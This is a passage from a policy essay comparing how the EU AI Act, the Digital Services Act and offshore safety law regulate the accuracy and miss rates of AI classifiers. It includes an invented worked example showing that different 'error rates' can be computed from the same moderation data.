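Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

Systems that continue to learn after release are exempt from a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so the exemption may not cover a classifier that engineers retrain every week and release as a new fixed version. The provider could still avoid a new assessment, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned for in the original assessment.

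Suppose the water company's provider raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the miss rate goes from 5% to 8%. If the original assessment allowed threshold changes only while the miss rate stayed below 6%, the provider has gone beyond its plan and may need a new assessment. If the assessment didn't mention thresholds, the provider has to argue about whether 8% is still appropriate. Either way, someone must first measure the miss rate. The AI Act requires a detailed description of planned changes and of how the system will continue to comply, but it has no equivalent of the FDA's detailed guidance on acceptance criteria and repeated use of test sets.

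Under the European Commission's text, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed high-risk areas, including critical infrastructure. This procedure is called internal control. In the eighth area, biometrics, only some systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation approved to carry out assessments. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. An AI shutdown system for a gas network could therefore enter service without the independent examination that British law requires for safety-critical elements offshore.

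### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The DSA covers the moderation classifiers that the AI Act mostly leaves out. Article 15 of the DSA requires online services, except most small ones, to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must include the purposes of any automated moderation, its safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Article 15(1)(e)). Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and give the accuracy indicators for each official EU language.

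Platforms at first chose their own formats and reporting periods. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 introduced common templates, with data collection from July 2025 and the first harmonised reports due in early 2026. The templates make reports easier to compare, but platforms can still produce their figures in different ways because their rules, samples and reviewers differ.

The DSA itself doesn't define accuracy or error. In an invented example, a platform receives 5 million posts in Dutch. Its classifier removes 10,000, of which 500 are harmless, and misses 20,000 harmful ones. Users appeal 300 removals, and the platform reverses 150.

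| Possible "error rate" (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 500 of 4,970,500 | 0.01% |
| All wrong decisions | 20,500 of 5,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 150 of 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Removals that were wrong | 500 of 10,000 | 5% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 150 of 300 | 50% |
| Harmful posts missed | 20,000 of 29,500 | 68% |

Each figure is a valid error rate, but only the last is a miss rate, and it takes the most work to measure. Wrongful removals are much easier to count because the DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for removals and a way to complain, so platforms already have records of both. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which reveals a few of the misses.

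Another weakness of the reversal rate is that it falls when appealing is difficult. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users properly explain or support their appeals. Meta disputed the finding. If such obstacles lead fewer people to appeal, a platform's error rate looks better even though its classifier is no more accurate.

The breakdown by language improves on a single average, but it covers only the EU's 24 official languages. These exclude Turkish and Arabic, which have many speakers in Europe, so the breakdown would not show the gap that the HateDay study found in Turkish.

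Error rates for small official languages can be imprecise because the samples are small. If reviewers check 50 removals in Maltese and find two errors, the measured error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to report sample sizes or intervals, so readers see them only if the platform chooses to include them.

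### Risk assessments and audits

Very large platforms and search engines have further duties that are closer to barrier management. Article 34 of the DSA requires them to assess systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, children and elections. They must consider how their moderation systems affect these risks, and must also assess the risks before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on them. Replacing the base model of a hate speech classifier might require such an assessment, though a small threshold change probably would not.

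Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as testing algorithms and adapting the speed and quality of moderation. Article 37 requires the platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the platform has a month to report what it has done about the recommendations or to justify not following them.

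The DSA requires an outside audit at fixed intervals, which the AI Act does not require for most systems. But the audit covers the platform's compliance with the DSA as a whole, and a platform can use hundreds of classifiers. An auditor can give a positive opinion after finding that the company publishes its accuracy indicators and follows its own procedures, without establishing how many threats written in Polish the classifier misses.

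The two laws overlap when a platform builds an AI system into its service. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising such systems under the AI Act, and makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the starting point for examining them. This avoids duplicate work. However, the authorities may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An audit finding about a weak safeguard might therefore be unavailable as evidence in an AI Act case.

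The table compares these duties with the offshore regime.

| | Offshore barriers | AI Act, high-risk systems | DSA, very large platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Operator, with an owner for each barrier in good practice | Provider | Platform, with an independent compliance function |
| Standard | Written, verifiable limits set by the operator | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared by the provider | Published accuracy indicators and "effective" measures against risk |
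| Test | At intervals set in advance for each element | Before release, then under the provider's monitoring plan | No fixed test of a classifier, but a risk assessment every year |
| Independent verification | Examination of safety-critical elements by a competent outsider | None for most listed areas, outside assessment for some products and biometric systems | Yearly audit of the platform's compliance |
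| Action on failure | Report the impaired control, add temporary measures or stop | Correct, withdraw or disable the system, and report serious incidents | Improve the measures and respond to the audit |

### Should the law set a number?

There are good arguments against a legal limit on miss rates. No single figure would suit a spam filter, a detector of bomb threats and a pressure sensor. A limit on misses alone would also encourage platforms to remove more legal speech, since the easiest way to meet it is to lower the classifier's threshold. Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users post, and a maximum miss rate for all posts would come close to imposing one.

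Offshore law doesn't set universal numerical limits either. The operator sets the limits but must write them down, and an independent person then checks whether the equipment meets them. The EU laws also leave the limits to companies, but for most classifiers they don't require companies to commit to a figure that an outsider can test.

DSA enforcement has not produced a performance standard for classifiers so far. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Proving that a classifier is inadequate would be harder, because the Commission would have to establish both the classifier's miss rate and the maximum acceptable rate.

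A platform can already provide that figure itself. Its Article 35 measures could include a miss-rate limit for each serious harm and language, the size and timing of the tests, and the precautions it will take if it exceeds a limit. The auditor could then draw a sample each year, have it labelled independently, and compare the measured miss rate with the platform's limit.
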